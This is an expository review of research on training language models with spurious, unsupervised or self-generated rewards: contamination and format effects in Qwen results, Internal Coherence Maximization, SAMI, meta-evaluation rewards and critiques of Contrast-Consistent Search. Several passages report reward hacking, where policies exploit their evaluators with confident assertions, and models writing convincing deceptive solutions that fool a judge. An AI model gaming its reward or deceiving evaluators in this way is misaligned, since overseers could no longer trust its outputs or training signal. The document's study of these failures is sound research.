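Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python while solving a problem, although it can't run the code. Shao and colleagues found code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers before training. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. After training with spurious rewards, about 90% or more of the answers contained code. Prompts and rewards designed to elicit more code also raised accuracy, which suggests that writing code helps and isn't just more common on easier problems.

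More frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain. If the share of answers with code rose from 65% to 90% and each kind of answer stayed as accurate as before, overall accuracy would rise from 49.4% to 57.6%. If every answer used code, it would reach 60.9%. Random rewards raised the model's accuracy to 70.8%, so almost half of the gain would still have to come from something else, such as better code or more answers in a readable form.

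### Format and understated baselines

A model can also score badly before training because of how the test prompts it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the assistant's turns, sharply lowered the accuracy of Qwen base models, which had not been trained on dialogue in that form. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy Qwen2.5-Math-7B had without the template.

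A different prompt can have a similar effect. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by Shao's team, reports that a prompt irrelevant to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. That is two points less than the gain from 300 steps of training with random rewards.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers, three of them on confidence rewards, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers had considerably understated the starting score, and in several the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested. For *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research's summary of the dispute gives a starting score of 64.3% instead of 49.4%. Compared with the higher score, random rewards add 6.5 points, rewards based on true answers add 14.2, and the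 format reward adds nothing. These differences are approximate because the 64.3% comes from a different test set-up.

Scores can also rise because the program that reads the answers recognises only certain formats. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested models that other teams had trained with true answers in mathematics, using multiple-choice questions from other fields. In one example, the base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model puts B in a box. A program that reads only boxes marks the base model's answer wrong. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the usual programs and 4.0 with a program that reads the answer in either form, so 82% of the reported gain came from format.

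In one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, however, almost none of the gain came from format. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base and the trained models boxed nearly every answer that Lyu's program could read, so missing boxes explain little of the gain there. Answers that break off or never reach a conclusion are a separate problem, which the format reward may reduce.

### Questions the model had already seen

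Benchmark questions and their solutions are on the web, so they can end up in a base model's training data, which is called contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested for it by giving models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released later, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

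They then wrote a generator for new arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. This result is consistent with the clipping explanation, because a memorised solution consists of likely tokens, while a typical token in the longer calculations had a probability of about 50%.

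Results on recent questions support the same conclusion. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised AIME 2024 accuracy by 10.2 points, while rewards based on true answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the training text of all their models, the spurious and weak rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewards based on true answers did clearly better.

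Neither comparison proves that memory is the cause. Long calculations with decimals leave little room for a better habit or format to help, so a model without any memorised answers might also fail to gain from random rewards there. Wu, Wang and colleagues looked for a task that a model does well but hasn't memorised. They chose Operation, a category of the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench. Neither model could complete a single truncated question word for word. They trained on a separate set of logic puzzles and measured accuracy on Operation, in per cent:

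| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2 | 60.4 |
| True answers | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| Majority vote | 56.4 | 67.2 |
| Entropy minimisation | 67.2 | 73.6 |
| Format | 37.2 | 68.8 |
| Incorrect labels | 60.8 | 70.0 |
| Random | 53.6 | 69.2 |

Random rewards helped both models, so contamination isn't necessary for the effect. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how well the model can already do the task, measured by its chance of getting at least one right answer in several attempts. Format is a simpler explanation for Llama's gain, since the format reward raised its score about as much as the random reward did, but it explains less than half of Qwen's gain.

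*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) located layers in the network that it links to retrieving memorised answers. It treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This partly assumes the conclusion, because learning to finish an answer properly would produce the same pattern.

Contamination is thus a strong explanation for the size of Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but it doesn't explain every gain from a random reward.

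### Controls for an unsupervised reward

The version of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning recommends runs with spurious rewards as a control, along with tests on diverse model families. Together with the findings on contamination and baselines, this gives four requirements for a claim that an unsupervised reward carries information:

1. The reward beats a random reward in otherwise identical training. Only the difference between the two runs can count as the reward's contribution.
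2. It does so in several model families, including at least one outside Qwen.
3. It does so on questions that the base model can't have seen, such as newly generated ones.
4. The trained model beats the original model with a good prompt, suitable sampling settings and a program that recognises answers in any reasonable form.

#### Majority vote

On MATH-500, models trained with majority-vote rewards scored higher than those trained with random rewards, by 5.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 11.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.9 for Llama. Zuo and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 60.5%, almost 20 points above the figure in *Mirage or Method?*. Against that higher baseline, majority-vote rewards still bring a gain (69.4%), but random rewards do not (57.5%). Llama's 37.7% after majority-vote training is below the 48.6% that Zuo and colleagues measured for the untrained model. Their own training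 method, TTRL, raised Llama to 63.7%, but Shao and colleagues found that TTRL often failed outside the Qwen family.

On Operation, the vote was barely better than a random reward for Qwen and slightly worse for Llama. The training puzzles may be the reason, because Qwen solved only 1.5% of the test puzzles of this kind before training, so its votes probably contained very little information. When Wu, Wang and colleagues used TTRL on the Operation questions themselves, Llama rose from 60.4% to 83.6%, well above its initial 16-answer vote of 73.6%. This is the most convincing result for voting outside mathematics, but it lacks a random-reward run on the same questions.

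#### Confidence rewards

Entropy minimisation beat random rewards for both models on MATH-500 and on Operation. Its smallest lead was 4.4 points, for Llama on Operation. The steps between scores suggest that the test has 250 questions, which would make that lead about 11 questions. Entropy minimisation still needs to be compared with a well-prompted baseline. It also lowered Qwen's accuracy on BBH, another reasoning test, from 45.2% to 37.5%.

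The evidence for self-certainty is weaker. Roy and colleagues report results only for Qwen models and include no random-reward run, and Zhao and colleagues saw no improvement in a Llama base model.

#### Evidence that doesn't rely on scores

Comparing updates avoids the problem of baselines. Wilson and colleagues found that updates from the majority vote pointed in almost exactly the same direction as updates from true answers. Updates from coin-flip rewards have no consistent direction, apart from the effect of clipping, so this is good evidence that the vote carried information. They made the comparison on a Qwen3 model, and it would be worth repeating on Llama or OLMo.

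## Can a model produce its own preference labels?

Most experiments with majority votes and confidence scores used problems that have a right answer. Developers use human preferences mainly to judge qualities that have no right answer, such as how helpful a reply is. To replace people here, a model would have to decide which of two replies is better. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues get these decisions from a base model with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge it already has rather than teaching it something new.

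### What Internal Coherence Maximization looks for

ICM turns each task into claims that are true or false. To compare two replies, the prompt contains a user's request, both replies and the claim that reply A is more helpful and harmless than reply B. The model then completes the sentence "I think this Claim is". ICM starts without any labels and searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another.

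The main measure of fit is mutual predictability, which is how well the base model can predict each label from all the others:

$$\mathcal P_\theta(D)=\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of labelled examples, $x_i$ is an example and $y_i$ is its label. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the base model assigns to $y_i$ when the prompt contains all the other examples with their labels, followed by $x_i$. The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises. If the correct solutions in the prompt are labelled True and the wrong ones False, the model can infer that the labels mark mathematical correctness and predict the next label.

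Labels that are all the same are also easy to predict, so ICM needs rules about which labels contradict each other. One rule is that A can't be better than B while B is better than A. Another is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. If $\mathcal I(D)$ counts the contradictions, the overall score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal P_\theta(D)-\mathcal I(D)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability. Wen and colleagues started with $\alpha = 50$ and sometimes reduced it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search. When they removed the rules, ICM almost always gave every comparison between replies the same label. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

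### Four statements about harmlessness

The paper illustrates the score with these statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them by a trick. Statements 1 and 2 must have different labels, and so must statements 3 and 4, which leaves four of the sixteen possible sets of labels. The table shows three of these four and one set that breaks the rules. The probabilities are invented for illustration. Each is the probability the model gives a label after seeing the other three.

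| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Contradictions | Probability of each label | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0 | 0.90 | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, False | 0 | 0.70 | −1.43 |
| False, True, True, False | 0 | 0.30 | −4.82 |
| True, True, True, True | 2 | 0.95 | −0.21 |

The last set is the most predictable, but the rules exclude it. Among the others, the first set is the most predictable because the base model associates both honesty and correct code with harmlessness. Knowing that statement 2 is true therefore makes statement 4 more likely to be true. The third set is hard to predict because it labels honesty harmless and correct code harmful.

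The second set reverses every label in the first, so it is equally orderly. It scores lower only because the model has learnt from its training text what people mean by "harmless".

### The search

A thousand examples have $2^{1000}$ possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM therefore uses a form of simulated annealing, a random search that often accepts a worse score early on and rarely does so later:

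1. ICM gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, preferably one that a rule connects to an example it has already labelled. It can also return to a labelled example, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. It gives this example the label that the base model finds most probable in view of all the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, ICM tries every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keeps the pair with the highest score.
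5. If the overall score has risen, ICM keeps the change. If the score has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, ICM keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as $10/(1+0.99\log n)$, where $n$ is the step number. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth. The repairs in step 4 matter because the penalty in $U(D)$ alone left many contradictions. ICM needs two to four steps per example on average. The base model then trains on the labels it produced.

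### How good are the labels?

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tests. The GSM8K task was to judge whether a solution is correct. Alpaca contains pairs of assistant replies. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Base model with a prompt | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on reference labels |
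|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human labels) |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels. The Alpaca result means something different, because human opinion is the only standard for Alpaca's labels. Each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority verdict of four. ICM's 2.5-point lead shows that it predicted a group's verdict better than training on individual verdicts did. It doesn't show that ICM identified the more helpful reply better than people did.

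The team also tried a task that people do badly, identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time. Training on ICM labels gave 79.7% accuracy, and training on correct labels gave 80.5%. The base model had evidently learnt more about how writing style relates to gender than the annotators could have taught it.

These results seemed too good to be true to the team, so they repeated the experiments with all labels deleted from the data file. One member also reproduced the findings with separate code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team then tested labels with the same number of errors in random places, and these gave clearly worse results.

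This appears to contradict Wilson and colleagues, who found that random errors in a reward cancel out and systematic ones cause the harm. The difference may come from how the models used the labels. Here, the team put the labels in a prompt, so there were no gradients across which random errors could average out, and those errors would have made the pattern harder to recognise.

ICM seems to work because it looks for labels that predict each other. An earlier method, contrast-consistent search, looks inside the network for a feature that satisfies logical consistency, without checking whether the labels predict each other. It reached 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca. ICM still can't recover a preference that the base model doesn't associate with the wording of the claim.

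### An assistant trained on its own comparisons

A method that produces comparisons can supply the data for a reward model without changing the rest of human preference training. Wen and colleagues tried this with Claude 4 Sonnet. The base model labelled 5,000 pairs of outputs for the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B", and they trained a reward model on these labels. They then trained an assistant by reinforcement learning against this reward model, using 250,000 episodes on tasks that included mathematics and instruction following. They trained a second assistant the same way, except that its reward model learnt from the human labels Anthropic uses in production.

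Real assistant data required a different version of the search, because a single example can run to thousands of tokens and hundreds of them don't fit into a prompt. This version divides the labelled examples into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on all the other groups and uses that copy to relabel the group. If labels contradict each other, it keeps the one predicted with the most confidence. It then repeats the procedure with a new division.

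The two assistants scored about equally on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also learnt faster, up to 2.5 times as fast on chat. The paper's first version used a different model for its assistant, so early summaries describe a different experiment. Wen and colleagues present the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant as research and don't say that Anthropic has used the method in a released model.

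A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored the assistants. It had probably learnt from human preferences, so it might favour the assistant trained with human labels, which would make parity more impressive. But it can also miss errors that people miss, so the scores might not show whether one assistant had learnt to write convincing falsehoods.

People still wrote the prompts, the consistency rule and the claim about being helpful, harmless and honest, and they chose the training tasks. They did not judge individual pairs for training. The first section's test is whether anyone's choice between two answers reaches the policy. By that test, the training counts as doing without human preference data, but the evaluation probably does not.

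When the reward models were tested on their own, self-labelling with ICM helped most when good labels were scarce. With 5,000 pairs each, human labels produced a better Claude 4 Sonnet reward model than ICM did on RewardBench, a standard test. Most of the reward models did little better than chance on the two hardest parts of this test, while the one trained on human labels reached 66%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM was slightly ahead. Reward models trained on 5,000 self-labelled pairs beat those trained on 512 human labels by 6% for Sonnet and 15.2% for Haiku.

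### Why coherent labels might be correct

ICM never consults the truth, so its accuracy needs explaining. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, base an explanation on compression. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ as the logarithm of their joint probability under a starting model, the prior:

$$\chi=\sum_k\log_2 P(a_k\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1})$$

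The negative of this number is roughly how many bits it takes to write down the whole set with a code based on the prior. Answers that follow a common pattern need fewer bits than unrelated ones.

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% never use it. Of that 70%, half have mustard on burgers and, independently, half have ketchup on fries. Mustard is then the most popular named sauce for burgers and ketchup for fries, at 35% each. But only 17.5% of people choose both, so that combination has a coherence of −2.5 bits, compared with −1.7 bits for mayonnaise on both. Coherence therefore favours answers that one person might give together over the best guess for each question separately.

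ICM's score differs slightly because it predicts each answer from all the others, not only from the earlier ones. Suppose 1% of people used honey on both foods and nobody used it on just one. Honey on either food would perfectly predict honey on the other, so mutual predictability would be at its maximum of zero, the same as for mayonnaise. But the coherence of honey would be −6.6 bits. ICM's score measures how tightly the answers fit together but may not reflect how rare the pattern is, which helps explain why ICM needs rules against giving every example the same label.

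The theory then treats coherence as regularisation, a preference for simple explanations that stops a learner from fitting accidents in its data. Suppose $N$ examples have correct labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every possible set of answers satisfies

$$\big|\text{overall accuracy}-\text{accuracy on the labelled examples}\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

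With 1,000 labelled examples and $\delta=0.05$, the difference is at most 23 percentage points for answers that take 50 bits to describe, and 45 points for answers that take 200. A learner should therefore look for answers that both match the labels and are highly coherent. Qiu and colleagues prove that the prior that gives the highest guaranteed accuracy is the one closest to the distribution that produces the correct answers, and they argue that a pretrained language model is the closest one available.

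This result depends on several assumptions, and some are far from how ICM works:

- **Labelled examples.** The bound is meaningless when $N$ is zero, and ICM has no labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues suggest that pretraining has already supplied the equivalent of labels, so that maximising coherence alone can be enough. They state this as a conjecture with an informal argument.
- **Order.** The joint probability must not depend on the order of the questions. This holds for an ideal Bayesian learner but only approximately for a language model reading a prompt.
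- **Extreme cases.** The proof about the best prior requires $\log_2(1/\delta)$ to be much larger than the description length. For answers that take 50 bits, $\delta$ must be far below one in a quadrillion. The guarantee is about worst cases, and the paper warns that another method could do better on typical ones.
- **A truthful prior.** A base model approximates what people write. If most texts repeat a misconception about the seasons, a consistent set of popular errors may be more coherent than the truth.

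The experiments are small, but their results are consistent with the general idea. In one, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B answered 100 GSM8K questions and then repeatedly revised its answers in view of the others. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Taking the best round from each run gives an average of 45.9%, but finding that round requires the true answers. On 200 separate questions, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%. Early runs sometimes collapsed, so the team made the model draw about half of its revisions from the original prompt. This works much like a KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting model.

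In another experiment, closer to the problem of misleading answers, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics questions and, when told to, convincing wrong ones. A judge with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones. But the honest solutions scored higher on how much they helped to predict solutions to related questions, so a solution can look plausible by itself and still fit badly with other mathematics.

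### Other reward models without human labels

Predicting labels jointly also helps find mistakes inside a solution. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the first wrong step in a mathematical argument. A language model reads several solutions in a row, with a plus or minus after each step, and scores each set of marks by the probability it assigns them. As with ICM, the score could be misleadingly high when all solutions had the same label, so the team added a correction.

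Joint scoring found errors better than judging each solution separately, raising a combined measure of accuracy on correct and faulty solutions from 26.6 to 39.8 on Omni-MATH. When the trained model chose the best of eight answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, average accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for reward models trained on labels.

The unsupervised version was also harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version trained on human step labels led to reward hacking within 50 updates, while the unsupervised one lasted the whole run. With Qwen2.5-7B, both eventually failed. Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why theirs was more robust. The scoring model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had already been post-trained, so human preferences may have entered through it.

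Similar work covers more general judgements. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that writes critiques, using the consistency of the model's own answers and critiques as the signal. This method beat ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning by 1.5% on average across five tests. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) reports that a reward model for instruction following did about as well with automatic labels as with human ones.

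Comparisons can also come from damaging good text. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) change one detail in an image caption, such as the colour of a fence, and train a small scorer to prefer the original. Built on a 32-billion-parameter model, the scorer beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, a test of judgements about images. However, the team used labelled data to choose which layer of the network the scorer reads.

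Their more important finding is that a reward model's test score is an unreliable guide to the policy it will produce. Two scorers trained on different kinds of edits had nearly the same accuracy on one benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging whether an answer described things that weren't in the picture. In a separate experiment, a scorer trained on the model's own checked mistakes reduced such errors in captions by 5.1 points, yet did worse on VL-RewardBench than the scorers trained on edits. This fits the Claude experiment, where the reward model with human labels was better on RewardBench but the two assistants performed equally well.

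### When people write only the principles

ICM needs one sentence describing what makes one reply better than another. In other methods, people write longer lists of principles or questions about an answer, and a model makes each judgement.

#### Making the principles visible in the answer

An early example is SAMI, the method in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024). A set of principles is called a constitution, and SAMI trains a model so that its responses depend strongly on the constitution in the prompt. The quantity to maximise is the mutual information between constitution $C$ and response $Y$, given the user's query $X$:

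$$I(C;Y\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,C)$$

The mutual information between the constitution and the response is zero if the model answers the same way whatever the constitution. With two equally likely constitutions, it reaches its maximum of one bit when every response reveals which one was in the prompt.

During training, the model writes responses under several constitutions and estimates how probable each response is under each of them. The loss is small when a response is most probable under the constitution it was written under. If its log-probability is 3 nats higher under that constitution than under a single alternative, the correct match gets a probability of 95% and the loss is 0.05 nats. If the response is equally probable under both, the loss is 0.69 nats.

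SAMI's objective rewards a response only for being recognisable as the product of its principles, without anyone comparing answers or a model judging their quality. A summary that looks scientific but contains errors can score as well as an accurate one if both are equally typical of responses written under the principle that summaries should be scientific. SAMI therefore relies on what the base model has already learned about following a principle well.

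*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* reports moderate results. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters won between 66% and 77% of comparisons with its base model on dialogue and summarisation. On dialogue, it won 55% to 57% against Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. With Llama 3 70B, the win rate over the base model reached 68% for principles used in training and 67% for new ones, so the model had learnt something about following principles in general. Language models, including an instruction-tuned one, wrote the constitutions, so the principles did not come purely from people.

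*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) applied SAMI to Llama 3.1 8B. The team first tried to have the base model write its own training responses, then switched to responses from the instruction-tuned version. With GPT-4 judging how well responses followed the principles, SAMI won 57.5% of comparisons with direct preference optimisation, a small lead. Because the training responses came from an instruction-tuned model, the experiment doesn't show that a base model can do this without one.

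#### Asking a model whether the answer is correct

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, have people write general questions such as "Is the answer correct?" An evaluator, which can be the model in training, reads each answer and the question. The reward is the log probability that it gives to the desired reply:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_j v_j\sum_k w_k\log p_{j,k}$$

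Here $p_{j,k}$ is evaluator $j$'s probability of the desired reply to question $k$, and the weights $v_j$ and $w_k$ are set by hand. With one evaluator and one question, raising the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 90% adds 0.59 to the reward. The reward is highest when the evaluator is certain of the desired reply, whether or not that reply is correct.

Training Qwen3-4B-Base with this reward, with the model judging its own work throughout, raised its GSM8K accuracy from roughly 30% to above 90%, almost exactly as fast as training with the true answers. Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish and box an answer, but we can't tell how much because the comparison has no run with a random or format-only reward.

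The wording of the evaluator's question can also control how the model reasons. Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in the training prompts, then replaced it with a random number at test time. Models trained with an answer key or with "Is the answer correct?" had learnt to argue for whatever number the prompt contained. A model whose evaluator was asked whether the solution followed logically from the question was still right over 80% of the time. An answer key can't distinguish a solution that follows logically from one that argues for a given number, because it checks only the final number.

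Long training ended in reward hacking. Accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, and the answers filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The policy had learned to exploit its evaluator, which tends to agree with confident assertions. This resembles what happened to the hurried human judges in the first section. The models in He and colleagues' Countdown experiment had also begun to exploit their own verdicts, but they recovered.

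Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy found arguments that most of them accepted. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator was given the true answers to 10% of the training problems, and declined only slightly when it was given 1%. Rentschler and Roberts therefore recommend their method as a complement to verifiable rewards. A quality such as helpfulness has no answer key, so someone would have to supply trusted judgements instead.

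## What does self-labelling find when the intended concept is not the most obvious one?

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) did well on concepts that a base model already associates with the wording of the task, such as whether a solution is correct. Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected it to fail. They imagined someone who prefers poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one contained the word "sun". They counted that poem as the better one, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM did no better than random guessing.

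ICM's score allows the right labels here, since preferring the sun poem in every pair breaks no consistency rule, and a model could probably continue the pattern after seeing enough examples of it. But the search favours labels to which the model already assigns high probability, and a base model's predictions about which poem is better have little to do with the sun. The concept lacks salience, which is how readily a model picks out a feature as the pattern in a set of examples.

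Guesswork is a fairly mild failure, because anyone who knows the intended preference would soon notice it. An error is harder to notice when the model finds a different concept and applies it consistently. Researchers first studied this problem in an older method for finding truth inside the network.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows even when its output is false. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it reads a text. It works as follows:

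1. Each yes–no question becomes two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. The model reads both statements, and CCS records the activations at the last token.
3. CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" statement and the average "No" activation from every "No" statement. Otherwise, the last word would be the most obvious difference between the two.
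4. A probe, which is a small classifier, learns to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true.

The probe has no labels to learn from. It minimises this loss, where $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ are its probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions of question $i$:

$$L_{\text{CCS}}=\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\big[p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\big]^2+\min\{p_i^+,p_i^-\}^2\Big)$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises uncertain answers, since a probe that always gave 0.5 would otherwise have zero loss. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and 1 and 0 have a loss of zero. The loss is also zero for 0 and 1, so it doesn't determine which answer is true. Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two readings was more accurate.

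CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. One result suggested that CCS could find knowledge that does not show in a model's answers. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

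### Why consistency does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes–no feature of the questions satisfies them. Let $h$ be 1 if a question has more than ten words and 0 otherwise, and suppose a probe gives $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. Then

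$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0$$

A probe that sorts questions by length therefore has the lowest possible loss, the same as one that always identifies the truth. Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for imperfect probes, using a slightly corrected loss. Replacing a probe's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses its answer to a question without changing this loss, so any probe can be turned into one that gives any other set of answers and has the same loss.

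The proofs cover all conceivable probes, but a real probe can use only features present in the activations, and training might still favour truth among them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Their prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. CCS had classified the reviews well without Alice in the prompt, but when she was added, it predicted her opinion accurately and failed to predict whether the review was positive.

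An experiment with a meaningless distraction had a similar result, so the failure isn't limited to prompts that invite the reader to follow Alice. When each prompt ended at random in "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by that word. Two standard techniques for finding groups in data, which don't use the consistency loss, also found the word instead of the sentiment. CCS seems to pick up whichever feature is most prominent.

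Burns had suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, so that people could list them and choose the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. All these beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. In a post about the paper, they said they were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help with alignment, and 70% confident that consistency methods in general would not.

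Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to this criticism. It excludes arbitrary labels, which a model can't predict from one another. But labels that copy Alice's opinion are also easy to predict once a few examples have shown the pattern. Mutual predictability therefore narrows the choice to patterns the model recognises, of which truth is only one.

### Tests on less convenient data

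Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test sets make self-labelling look better than it is. In these sets, truth is often the most salient feature, about half of the examples are true, and every question has an answer. The researchers built datasets that each lack one of these properties and tested Llama 3.1 base models on them.

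| Difficulty | Data | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| A distracting feature | Mathematics solutions, political statements, news comments | 8 billion |
| Mostly or only one kind of example | Mathematics solutions | 8 billion |
| Mostly or only one kind of example | Computer commands | 8 and 70 billion |
| Questions with no factual answer | Mathematics solutions mixed with political opinions | 70 billion |

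Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapped prompting, in which a model repeatedly labels examples and the labels are added to its next prompt. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, had found that this gives labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. The other unsupervised methods were CCS and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most. They also tested an easy-to-hard method, training a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applying it to the harder task. For comparison, they ran random probes, plain prompts, and prompts and probes with correct labels.

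#### A professor's opinion and a politician's party

In the mathematics test, the model had to judge which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem, one right and one wrong, was more correct. The team added a sentence in which a professor gives the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random, so the professor was right half of the time. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. A method that is normally right 80% of the time would lose 10 points if it followed the professor on a third of the pairs.

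Less prominent distractions reduced accuracy less. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when one solution had extra exclamation and question marks, and most stayed within 2 points when one solution was in the past or future tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

The political test used LIAR, a dataset of statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, the methods' labels mostly matched the stance, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the labels still matched the stance better than the facts for every method except the ensembles of PCA probes described below. An 8-billion-parameter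 model may lack the information to judge many of these statements, but that doesn't explain why the labels followed political stance, because missing information alone would produce scattered errors.

The result was similar for news comments. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. The prompt named the intended concept in each case, so a clear instruction doesn't always produce labels for that concept.

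#### When nearly all the examples are of one kind

People looking for rare failures, such as malicious code, will have mostly harmless examples. CCS should do badly on such data because it subtracts the average activation. Suppose that truth adds 1 to an activation for correct claims and subtracts 1 for wrong ones. Subtracting the average changes nothing if half of the claims are correct, because the average is 0, but if all are correct, the average is 1 and subtracting it removes the truth signal.

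As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse on GSM8K when the training set contained only correct solutions. They should have failed for the same reason when it contained only wrong solutions, but they did about as well as on balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

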